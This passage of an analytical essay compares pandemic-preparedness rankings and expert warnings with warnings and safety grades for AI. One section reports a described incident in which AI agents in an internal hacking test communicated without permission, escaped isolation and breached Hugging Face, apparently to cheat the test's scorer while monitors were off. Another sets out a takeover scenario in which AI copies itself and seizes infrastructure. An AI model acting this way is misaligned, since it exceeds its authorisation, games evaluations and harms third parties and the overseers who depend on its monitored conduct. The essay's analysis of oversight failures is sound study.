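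Part of the problem may be that the index averages its categories, which lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, even though some parts of a pandemic response depend on each other. Suppose a country can identify 90% of infected people, but only 20% of those agree to stay at home. The average is 55%, yet the country isolates only 18% of infected people (0.9 × 0.2). So a country with excellent laboratories and very little public confidence in its government could do worse than its overall score suggests. The United States scored zero for public confidence, and this had little effect on its total of 83.5.

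Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues emphasize the risk environment, the category most strongly linked to excess deaths. The United States ranked 30th of the 57 high-income countries in this category, while Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, which had some of the lowest mortality ratios, all ranked in the top 20. The researchers attribute New Zealand's success to strong leadership, clear communication and quick approval of the tools it needed.

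This explanation would have been less convincing before the pandemic. The ranks come from the 2021 edition of the index. In the 2019 edition, the United States scored 78.2 for its risk environment and New Zealand 77.2, so a reader who looked only at that category would have expected the two countries to do about equally well. The three successful countries are also islands, which can close their borders more easily.

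In 2019 Britain had the highest score in the world for rapid response, 91.9. Public documents could show that it had a pandemic plan and held exercises, but it was harder to tell from them that the plan suited only influenza, or that the government had not implemented most of the lessons of Exercise Cygnus.

Australia, South Korea and Denmark scored high and were also able to use the capacities they had. Australia and South Korea were among the best performers in the OECD by May 2020, and Goldschmidt says that fewer people than usual died in Denmark during part of the pandemic. Iceland ranked only 58th but was largely successful at preventing both infections and deaths, according to Bollyky and colleagues. Some of these countries may have been lucky, but their results are too consistent with those of New Zealand and Singapore for luck to be the only explanation. All of them had governments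 that could carry out decisions quickly.

Goldschmidt argues more generally that to predict how a country will do in a pandemic, an index would have to measure the country's capacity and also forecast how its leaders will use it. He considers that close to hopeless. On this view, the index can still be a sound inventory of capacity even if leaders respond too late, but a high score is less valuable, because having everything on the list improves a country's chances without guaranteeing a good outcome.

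### What researchers still dispute

The largest disagreement is about how many people died in the poorest countries. For countries with preparedness scores below 40, IHME's estimates of excess deaths were generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Poorly prepared countries did worse than well-prepared ones according to IHME's figures, but WHO's showed no clear difference.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues prefer IHME's figures because the other two sets depend more on officially reported deaths, which they think are far too low in these countries. They cite a study in Zambia that tested people after death and found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. That is a good reason to distrust official figures, but it does not show that IHME's estimates are right. Almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa lack complete death records, so IHME had to estimate their excess deaths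 with a statistical model. If the model assumes that countries with weaker institutions or health systems had more deaths, part of the link between the index and deaths may come from the model itself.

To avoid such models, researchers have to leave out countries without good records, as Jang and colleagues did. Their 59 countries are mostly well-off, so we can learn little from their results about places where basic improvements might matter most. Much of the world may never have better records of deaths in 2020 and 2021, so this dispute may never be settled.

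It is also unclear which parts of preparation matter. In the 2021 data, Jang and colleagues found that only early detection and the risk environment had a clear link with excess deaths. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues found links for most categories, but the link was by far the strongest for the risk environment, especially government effectiveness. A health ministry cannot make the whole government effective by buying laboratory equipment. If the strongest link is with good government in general, a country that copies only the technical parts of a successful neighbour's programme may not do as well as that neighbour.

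All these studies compare whole countries in a single period, so none can prove that preparation caused the lower death rates. Countries that prepare for pandemics also tend to do many other things well, and adjusting for income removes only some of those differences.

Even the most favourable result doesn't show what any particular precaution would achieve, because the index combines hospital beds, laws, laboratories and public confidence into one number, whereas a finance minister has to decide about each separately. In the 2023 study, countries with better emergency plans and better systems for investigating cases had somewhat fewer excess deaths than others of similar income. Rehearsing emergency plans, one of the measures Gates had recommended in 2015, was also associated with fewer excess deaths, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

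## What does the preparedness ranking imply for heeding warnings about AI?

Some of the experts who warned about pandemics also tried to measure which countries were ready for one. The hosts of Event 201, for example, helped make the GHS Index. A health minister who trusted these experts completely would have taken the United States or Britain as a model, and both then did badly against COVID-19. The index's makers later acknowledged in a GHS Index news item that they had not anticipated a poor response from high-scoring countries such as the United States.

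People who were right about the hazard were therefore poor judges of who would cope with it. A government that decides to "listen to the experts" about AI still has to choose among licensing developers, paying for safety research, monitoring models and halting their training. An expert who is right about the danger may still be wrong about which of these would work.

Critics can add that pandemic experts misjudged which countries would cope, even with several influenza pandemics, SARS, MERS and Ebola to learn from. Nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who recommend safeguards against one have far less experience to draw on.

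### Three replies

The index's makers never called any country ready, as its defenders point out, and this supports the pandemic warnings' claim about readiness. But the makers also treated differences between scores as meaningful. In their early statement on the American response, the GHS Index team wrote that the country's top score should put it in a good position to model best practices for others. The United States had scored 43 points above the world average. If a gap that large does not predict which countries will cope, a government cannot rely on the score to decide what to buy.

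Corrected data support the index more than the raw death counts of 2020 did, though researchers disagree about how much more. In the most favourable estimate, ten extra points on the index were associated with almost a quarter fewer age-corrected excess deaths. If preparation caused that whole difference, it prevents a substantial share of deaths, but if wealth and good government caused it, that share could be close to zero. The corrections counter the claim that preparation was useless or harmful, but its benefit remains very uncertain.

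The Global Health Security Index puts much of the blame on leaders who did not use the capacities they had. It argues that South Korea and Thailand had capacities similar to those of the United States and used them far more effectively.

This may be right, and it matters for deciding whom to blame. But a finance minister who is considering a precaution also needs to know how likely it is that anyone will use it. Suppose a precaution averts a share a of the loss if leaders use it and nothing if they do not, and the chance that they use it is u. The share it can be expected to avert is then e = a × u, and the action threshold becomes

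p > C / (a × u × L).

With a loss of 100, a cost of 1 and a share of 40%, the threshold is 2.5% if leaders are certain to use the precaution. It rises to 5% if the chance that they use it is 50%, and to 25% if that chance is 10%. The risk of a leadership failure therefore still weakens the case for buying the capacity, unless the government can also make its use more likely.

Blaming leaders can also excuse any failure of the index after the fact. To avoid this, the index would have to identify in advance which countries' leaders would respond badly. Its developers want to add measures of national leadership, testing strategies and medical supply chains, but Goldschmidt doubts that anyone can forecast how leaders will behave.

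The objection and these replies all concern the remedy claim, specifically e, the share of the loss that a precaution would avert. They don't bear on the hazard claim, because COVID-19 would have been just as real if the scores had been random numbers. The GHS Index's record is therefore a reason to demand better evidence for proposed safeguards, and a critic who cites it to show that AI is not dangerous has drawn the wrong conclusion.

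If someone thinks a disaster is likely and learns that measures for coping with it work badly, they may reasonably put more effort into preventing it rather than do less.

### Grades for AI companies

The closest counterpart to the GHS Index in AI grades companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers assessed nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas:

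- risk assessment;
- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The chatbot developers xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety. Even the top-ranked company is not ready, much like the top-ranked country in the GHS Index.

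The institute based its grades mainly on policies, research papers, technical descriptions of models and press reports that it collected up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine companies also completed its survey. The institute says that it cannot verify what individual companies claim and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company that does little about safety from one that discloses little.

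Some of the evidence does concern performance. In the "current harms" area, reviewers considered how models behaved on standard safety tests and how companies had handled serious incidents, but several reviewers thought good test results understated the real risk.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers are well known for the same concern. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers build in their own safety controls. Readers who disagree with the reviewers about what makes a company safe will find their grades less useful.

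The institute's published method includes no check on whether companies with better grades go on to cause less harm. Such a check would be difficult because, with only nine companies, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The early studies of the GHS Index found no correlation that strong. Reviewers also now count past incidents towards the grade, so incidents would have to be removed from the grades before the two could be compared.

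### Grades for countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an AI Preparedness Index, which Melina (2024) introduced in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* as a guide to how well 174 economies could take advantage of AI and handle its effects on jobs. It does not measure safety. Its components, listed in the IMF's technical note *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, include internet access, digital skills, research spending, tariffs and the reliability of the post. The IMF scores each component from 0 for the lowest country to 1 for the highest, averages the scores within each of four areas, and then averages the four results.

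The data come from official statistics and surveys, including opinion surveys. The index is somewhat relevant to warnings about unemployment, because it counts retraining programmes and social protection, but it is almost irrelevant to warnings about misuse or loss of control. A country could score close to 1 even if nobody in its government knew what to do about a dangerous AI system.

IMF staff checked that another way of combining the data gave equivalent results, which tests the arithmetic but not whether the index predicts anything. The scores can be roughly compared with one outcome, Microsoft's figures on the use of generative AI in 2025. According to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, Singapore scored 0.80 and the United States 0.77, both among the highest. The Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows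 close behind* reports that 60.9% of working-age people in Singapore used generative AI, the second-highest share in the world. The United States came 24th with 28.3%, partly because of lower public trust. Two countries are too few to prove much, and personal use is only one part of adoption, but a high American score again did not mean a high rank in practice.

Other indexes of AI readiness often disagree with one another. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI*, compared five of them and found an average correlation of 0.47, which fell to 0.33 when he added two more. The IMF's index and one from Oxford Insights, a consultancy, had a correlation of 0.93. Such close agreement doesn't prove that either index is accurate, since the GHS Index and WHO's outside assessments also agreed closely, and countries that scored higher on either one tended to report more deaths in early 2020.

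Levy Yeyati also argues that governments "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies or chasing patents to improve their rank. AI companies face the same temptation, since it is easier to publish a better safety policy than to follow one.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. It is a plan, much like Britain's influenza strategy, and outsiders treat it as evidence of readiness.

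*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores cover only what companies have written. They can reveal a missing audit or a vague promise, but not whether engineers follow the framework when they are busy, or whether following it would prevent an accident.

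The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that five of the nine companies they assessed had published a framework. The thresholds for stronger safeguards were rarely numerical, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its commitments. OpenAI's framework also allowed the company's leaders to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group.

Companies' reports on their own models cannot fully replace outside evidence. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI says in its *AI Index Report 2026* that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

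### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had already published and revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, by July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, were taking an internal test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had intended to keep them off the internet.

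OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) blamed both the behaviour of the company's models and gaps in its safeguards. OpenAI had strong protections for models in public use but had not extended all of them to internal tests. Its monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on the tests in question. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls used in its public product reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

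If those figures are right, OpenAI's safeguards had a high a, but u was zero for these tests. The figures may be too favorable, however, because OpenAI produced them after the attack, with monitoring it had improved using its knowledge of what the agents did. The version available in July might have missed more.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

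OpenAI also invited an outside investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist whose interview had alarmed Gates, and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat.

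The outside investigators were unpaid, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. The account of missed signals and absent safeguards therefore comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent embarrassing failures, but it had reason to present them as fixable.

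OpenAI then tightened its controls. It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests that involve tools, and in the corresponding training. It is isolating test systems more strictly and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also strengthened its existing incident response plan with clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm and who can halt or restart a run. When a very serious alert arrives, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

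That same month, the AI Safety Index had named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its tests, but had given it a D+ in existential safety, which includes internal monitoring. It also advised the company to assess the risks of using models internally before that use became widespread. This advice concerned nearly the same weakness that led to the attack, much as the United States' score of zero for public confidence had reflected a real problem before COVID-19. The agents sent their first unauthorised message on 12 May, three weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but reviewers who relied on public documents and a survey could not have seen it.

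This one case shows that a company can have a published framework and a relatively good grade and still not be ready. It cannot show that frameworks are useless, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without one, or how many incidents such frameworks have prevented. People are also discussing this case because the safeguards failed, so it was selected for its outcome, as COVID-19 was.

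The attack also doesn't show that OpenAI is less careful than its competitors. If two companies each have ten serious incidents a year, and one detects and publishes eight while the other detects and publishes one, the first will look eight times worse. Countries that recorded their COVID-19 deaths fully had the same disadvantage when compared with countries that didn't.

The attack does support one claim about the danger, that AI agents can take harmful actions nobody ordered. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Like COVID-19, it both made the danger more credible and showed that some preparations had not worked.

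### What a better test would need

A better test would measure whether people use their safeguards as well as whether they have them. For example, an examiner could run an unannounced exercise, triggering a realistic but harmless alert and timing how long staff take to stop the activity. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would make a good standard because it would be clear whether the company had met it.

The examiner would have to return later to see whether the company had fixed what went wrong. Britain's Exercise Cygnus exposed serious gaps in 2016, and the government did not fix most of them. Research on COVID-19 has not clearly shown that countries that rehearsed their plans had fewer deaths, so a company should not get full marks just for holding an exercise.

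Outsiders also need enough access to check what a company tells them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no developer obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that some paid their outside testers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation requires running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand transcripts and time with its staff. That is a good start, but an examiner should also be able to choose which events to look at. Hallett's inquiry, for example, could compel witnesses and demand documents about years of British planning.

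It is harder to find out whether a company follows its plan even when doing so is expensive. Useful evidence would include how often it has delayed a release because a safeguard was not ready, how often its leaders have overruled their safety advisers, and what share of its risky tests ran with monitoring switched on. In June 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored its models, but the share of tests it monitored would have revealed a gap in that monitoring.

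The people who make these indexes could also test their judgment. Before the next edition, they could publish a forecast of which companies will detect problems late or respond badly, then compare it with what happens. They would need to count near misses and small incidents, because there are few companies to compare and the grades should be checked before a catastrophe happens.

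## Do warnings about AI resemble warnings about pandemics where it matters?

The GHS Index's record concerns whether precautions work. The Cassandra argument also depends on its sixth step, that warnings about AI resemble the pandemic warnings in the respects that made it a mistake to ignore them. Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two American national security experts who had worked at the White House, examined both kinds of warning in their 2017 book *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. The book came out more than two years before COVID-19, so they did not choose pandemics because the warning had come true.

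### Clarke and Eddy's test

Clarke and Eddy began with seven disasters that somebody had correctly foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. From these cases they drew up a checklist of 24 factors, which they called the "Cassandra coefficient". It covers four subjects:

- the warning itself, including whether the predicted event has ever happened and whether it sounds outlandish;
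- the decision makers, including whether anyone is clearly responsible for acting;
- the person giving the warning, including whether they are a proven expert who relies on data;
- the critics, including whether they dispute the data or simply dismiss the warning.

According to IBM, an analyst rates each factor as high, medium, low or absent. In *Warnings*, a review of the book, Garber (2017) explains that Clarke and Eddy did not want a formula and left the analyst to weigh the factors by judgment.

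Clarke told Big Think that the person giving the warning matters most. He looks for internationally recognised experts who feel a personal duty to speak up, often run the programme that collects the data, and have typically never predicted a disaster before. In a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said such people ask other experts to prove them wrong.

Clarke hopes the checklist can show who is right. Its factors are sensible things to check, but many of them only help to explain why people ignore a warning. Decision makers find an unprecedented event hard to take seriously whether or not it is coming, so an unfounded warning can score highly because it is easy to dismiss.

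The seven original cases also suffer from selection on outcome, since the warning came true in all of them. Most of the seven warners may well have been experts who relied on data, but that shows little unless such people were rarer among those who gave false warnings. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who invests for a living, makes this objection to the book's chapter on the 2008 banking crisis, which features an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup. The blogger replies that thousands of equally competent people warn about particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because he can't tell their good warnings from their bad ones.

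He also tried the checklist on the warnings about Madoff, whom the analyst Harry Markopolos had reported to the American financial regulator six times. He ended up giving them a fairly low priority, although Madoff really was a fraud. For other warnings, including the joke about the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (water), he kept getting "maybe". Another reader might score these cases differently, but a useful test should at least give a clear answer in a case it was partly based on.

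### How Garrett and Yudkowsky fared

In the second half of the book, Clarke and Eddy discussed seven people whose warnings had not yet come true. These people warned about pandemics, AI, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, gene editing and internet-connected household devices.

For pandemics they chose Laurie Garrett, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist who had published *The Coming Plague* in 1994. The New York Times article *She Predicted the Coronavirus. What Does She Foresee Next?* says they credited her with foreseeing both the impact of HIV and the global spread of more contagious pathogens. COVID-19 later supported their view of her. Eddy told Big Think in 2020 that the pandemic was the most foreseeable catastrophe he could think of.

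Clarke and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as their warner about AI. He argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably wipe them out unless its makers had given it suitable values from the start. In a 2017 essay for GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern-day Cassandra but did not answer. Clarke concluded only that people should listen to the seven living warners and examine their data, even when most experts disagree. Anyone who argues that the book was right about pandemics and is therefore probably right about AI credits Clarke and Eddy with a verdict they did not reach.

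AI got into the book after Eddy changed Clarke's mind about it. Clarke told Big Think that he had not thought AI was a problem, since anyone could unplug a computer that misbehaved, but Eddy pointed out that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking were worried. Clarke acknowledged that these were not experts in AI. By his own standard, their concern was a reason to look for an expert but could not substitute for an expert's judgment.

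Neither Garrett nor Yudkowsky fully fits Clarke's description. Garrett reported on scientists' data instead of collecting her own, and she had predicted a disaster before, though that ought to count in her favour because she was right. Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), and that failed prediction counts against him.

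A person with a poor record can still have a good argument, so we have to compare the evidence for warnings about AI with the evidence for warnings about pandemics to find out whether they deserve the same response.

### Precedent

There have been enough epidemics for researchers to estimate how often a very bad one occurs. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had changed how epidemics ended, and they left out COVID-19 because it was still going on. For each epidemic with a known death toll they calculated its intensity:

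intensity = deaths / (duration in years × world population).

They then combined the spread of intensities with the number of new epidemics per year. If P(i) is the chance that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, the chance that n independent epidemics all stay below it is P(i)ⁿ. They averaged this over the numbers of epidemics recorded in each year from 2000 to 2019 to get the current risk.

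Among the more intense epidemics, the chance of reaching a given intensity falls by only about 39% each time that intensity doubles (2^−0.71 is about 0.61). Extreme pandemics are therefore more common than one might guess from typical outbreaks.

| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average interval | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 82% |
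| COVID-19 if nobody had tried to slow it | 2.63 | 209 years | 38% |
| Influenza of 1918 | 5.7 | 400 years | 22% |

The 38% is from Marani and colleagues. The same formula gives the other two percentages: 1 − (1 − 1/T)¹⁰⁰, where T is the average interval in years.

These numbers are less exact than they look. The 59-year figure is based on officially recorded deaths, which were well below the true total, so a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 actually was should be rarer than the figure implies. Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 flu has varied sevenfold over four centuries. The journal also published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Even so, a government can check the historical record for itself and see that the yearly risk of a severe pandemic is somewhere around 1%.

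Nobody can make such a table for AI, because AI has never caused a global catastrophe. Sceptics reasonably regard this as the biggest difference between the two kinds of warning. Predictions of doom are easy to make when there is no record to check them against, and The Guardian's review mentions two that failed: Malthus's forecast of a population disaster and the warnings about the Y2K computer bug.

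People who worry about AI reply that every new danger lacks a precedent until the first disaster. Clarke calls the reluctance to believe in such dangers "first occurrence syndrome" and gives the example of New Orleans, which had never flooded as badly as it did after Hurricane Katrina. AI's record without a catastrophe is also very short. If systems able to cause one had existed for three years, even a risk as high as 20% a year would leave a 51% chance (0.8³) that nothing had happened yet.

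The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that AI is safe, but it also leaves governments without a historical rate from which to estimate p, the probability in the action threshold. They have to base that estimate on an argument about how the disaster would happen.

### The path to harm

Long before COVID-19, scientists understood how a pandemic would kill people. A virus passes from animals to humans and spreads between people faster than health workers can isolate the sick, until patients fill the hospitals. Experts disagreed about which virus it would be and how deadly, but they did not dispute that each of these steps could occur.

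A catastrophe through loss of control would involve steps that nobody has seen. Yudkowsky's view, as Clarke and Eddy describe it, is roughly that AI systems will learn to improve themselves and become far more intelligent than people, perhaps very suddenly, and that their goals will differ from ours. They would copy themselves to servers around the world and take over power grids, factories and anything else connected to the internet, and by then people could no longer stop them.

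Small disagreements about each step compound into a large disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. With four steps, someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 41% for the catastrophe (0.8⁴). Someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 6%, and someone who gives each 20% arrives at 0.16%. None of the three can cite a historical frequency to correct the others. The method can also underestimate the risk, because a catastrophe might happen in a way the steps don't cover.

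Critics think the steps are too vague to assess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, offers theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where they had expected evidence. They were defending their own work on AI, which their critics say will destroy the world. But Kraus (2025), a reviewer without that motive, gives the complaint some support in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which also treats central parts of the case as open. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write, in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, that nobody knows where the point of no return is.

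Defenders of warnings about AI can answer that people often predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster will lose, though nobody can say in advance which moves will decide the game. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a detailed story of how an AI would win. However, we expect the beginner to lose because grandmasters have beaten beginners thousands of times. There is no such record of conflicts between people and advanced AI, and people might be able to switch the AI off, an option that has no equivalent in chess.

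Switching off an AI system is harder than Clarke first assumed, because its developer may not notice right away that it is doing harm, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the warnings about extinction depend on such systems being able to keep control after people notice, and that attack does not show that they can.

Uncertainty about how AI will develop also makes it harder to choose a remedy than it was for pandemics, where a better supply of masks would have helped against almost any respiratory virus. In their book, Clarke and Eddy wrote that Yudkowsky wanted "checks and balances" so that people could audit and control a growing AI. Bayesian Investor objects that if an AI could leap far ahead of human intelligence, as Yudkowsky expects, such checks would work about as well as mice trying to control humans. They make sense if AI improves gradually. People who agree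 that AI is dangerous may therefore favor opposite policies, depending on how fast they expect it to improve.

### Agreement among experts

According to MIT News, Clarke said that decision makers who hear a warning ask, "Who else believes you?" He presented this question as an obstacle for people who see a danger before their colleagues do. It can be one, but it is also a sensible question from someone who cannot check the evidence personally.

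By 2019, many expert bodies had given much the same warning about pandemics. People outside the field agreed about the basic risk too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was 0.85% among biological risk experts and 1% among superforecasters.

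For other biological catastrophes, such as those involving engineered pathogens, the experts' estimates were generally higher than the superforecasters', and the two groups were further apart than on natural outbreaks. One explanation is that both groups could start from the same history for natural outbreaks but had to rely on their own judgment for the rest. If so, we should expect even wider disagreement about loss of control of AI, because there is less history to draw on than there is for biological weapons.

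Expert opinion on AI is also easy to misreport. Clarke and Eddy wrote in 2017 that nearly every computer scientist and neuroscientist with relevant expertise expected an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving itself, within 70 years. Bayesian Investor replied that fewer than half did, and suspected that they had confused it with the much more common prediction that AI would reach human ability. The surveys that Chivers used, with their one-in-six chance of an extremely bad outcome, date from 2014 and 2016. They are useful as history, but they predate the systems people now worry about.

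The people who warn about AI can also appear more united than they are, because they fear different harms. If a hundred people each warn of a different danger, only one person is warning of each. Barnett and colleagues say they found "no standard argument to respond to" among their critics. Nearly all the pandemic experts, by contrast, warned of a contagious disease that spreads worldwide.

Agreement has limits as evidence. British advisers agreed with one another about influenza, and Hallett found that their agreement did harm. Experts who have read the same papers and trained in the same departments may all make the same mistake. A government needs agreement between people who reached the conclusion independently, preferably including some who had hoped to find it wrong.

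### What the warners stand to gain

Many people who warn about AI also build it or have money in it, including Gates, Musk and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Clarke, too, was advising an AI security company when he and Eddy published their essay about Yudkowsky.

A suspicious listener can easily explain why people who sell AI would exaggerate its dangers. A product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, so the warning advertises it to customers and investors. The warning may also lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow and a small competitor can't. Transformer's *Book Review* observes that warnings about the potential power of AI have been "intoxicating" as well as alarming, and an ambitious engineer might take them as a reason to work on AI.

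But a company usually has strong reasons to call its product safe. Clarke mentions the tobacco industry, which paid experts to say that smoking was not a problem. An AI company that admits its systems could kill people invites regulation and lawsuits, and gives customers a reason to go elsewhere. Lawyers usually find a statement more believable when it harms the person who makes it, and call it testimony against interest. Clarke and Eddy made a similar case for Jennifer Doudna, who warned about a gene-editing technique she had helped to invent.

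A warning about AI is weaker evidence of danger if the speaker would probably have given it even if the danger were not real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive who benefits from attention would warn of a disaster with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 80/60, or about 1.3, so a listener who started at 10% should move to about 13%. Now suppose a different executive, who would lose money by speaking, would give the same warning with 30% probability if the danger were real and only 5% if it were not. Hearing it from this executive multiplies the odds by six, so the listener should move from 10% to 40%.

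One way to tell which kind of executive is speaking is to look at what the proposal would cost their company. Clark's suggestion that Britain hire 10 to 20 analysts would cost Anthropic nothing. His statement that slower development would probably be good goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, but only mildly, because he made it conditional on competitors slowing down too. A company that delayed a profitable product for safety reasons, without a promise from competitors to do the same, would give much stronger evidence that it believed its own warning.

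Pandemic experts had interests too. Public health agencies wanted larger budgets, and Bayesian Investor remarked in 2018 that he would expect specialists to call precautions inadequate however good they were. His reasoning was sound, although COVID-19 showed that the specialists' complaints were largely correct. Government ministers in 2019 could check such complaints by counting masks and laboratories themselves. Outsiders find it much harder to inspect an AI company's unreleased models, so they depend more on what insiders choose to tell them.

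Critics of the warnings also have something to lose. According to Ethics Unwrapped, AI scientists and investors may underestimate the likelihood of an AI takeover because they have trouble picturing one, while they can easily picture what a halt would do to their jobs and money. If some people with a stake in AI give the warnings and others distrust them, counting the interested parties on each side does little to show whether the warnings are right. Evidence that others can check, such as a transcript or a repeatable test, is useful whoever paid for it.

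### When AI could help to cause a pandemic

The same-hazard version of the argument avoids most of these difficulties, but it still needs evidence that AI makes a deliberate or accidental release of a pathogen more likely. The historical table doesn't provide that evidence because it shows only how often past epidemics occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, both as things stood and if AI had certain abilities.

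The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years at those rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% without the new abilities and 14% with them. Even if each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the extra risk would mean an average of 1,200 more deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000).

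These figures exclude natural outbreaks, so 0.3% is not the total risk of a pandemic. They also don't establish Gates's claim that AI-assisted bioterrorism is a greater risk than a natural pandemic. Marani and colleagues' intervals of 59 and 209 years correspond to yearly chances of 1.7% and 0.5% for a natural event like COVID-19. The experts' 1.5% falls between the two but includes epidemics far smaller than COVID-19.

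All the estimates are informed guesses about something very rare, and nobody will be able to score them properly for decades. But the condition attached to the higher figure is less remote than it sounds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that leading models already outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving.

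Written tests don't measure the practised manual skill that laboratory work requires, or whether a beginner knows what to ask an AI and understands the answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, run by the organisation Active Site. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models. They registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the results. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

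In the best experiment on the subject, AI did not help beginners finish. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, in which a chatbot turns anyone into a capable virologist. But only about four novices with AI and five without it finished. Even if ten with AI had succeeded, the difference could still have been due to chance. The trial could have detected an enormous effect, but it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

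The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since then. Its participants were beginners, so it cannot show how much AI would help someone with scientific training, or a group with money and several years to work. But an attacker would have to do more than finish a laboratory task, so even a large improvement in that task would not raise the overall risk by the same amount.

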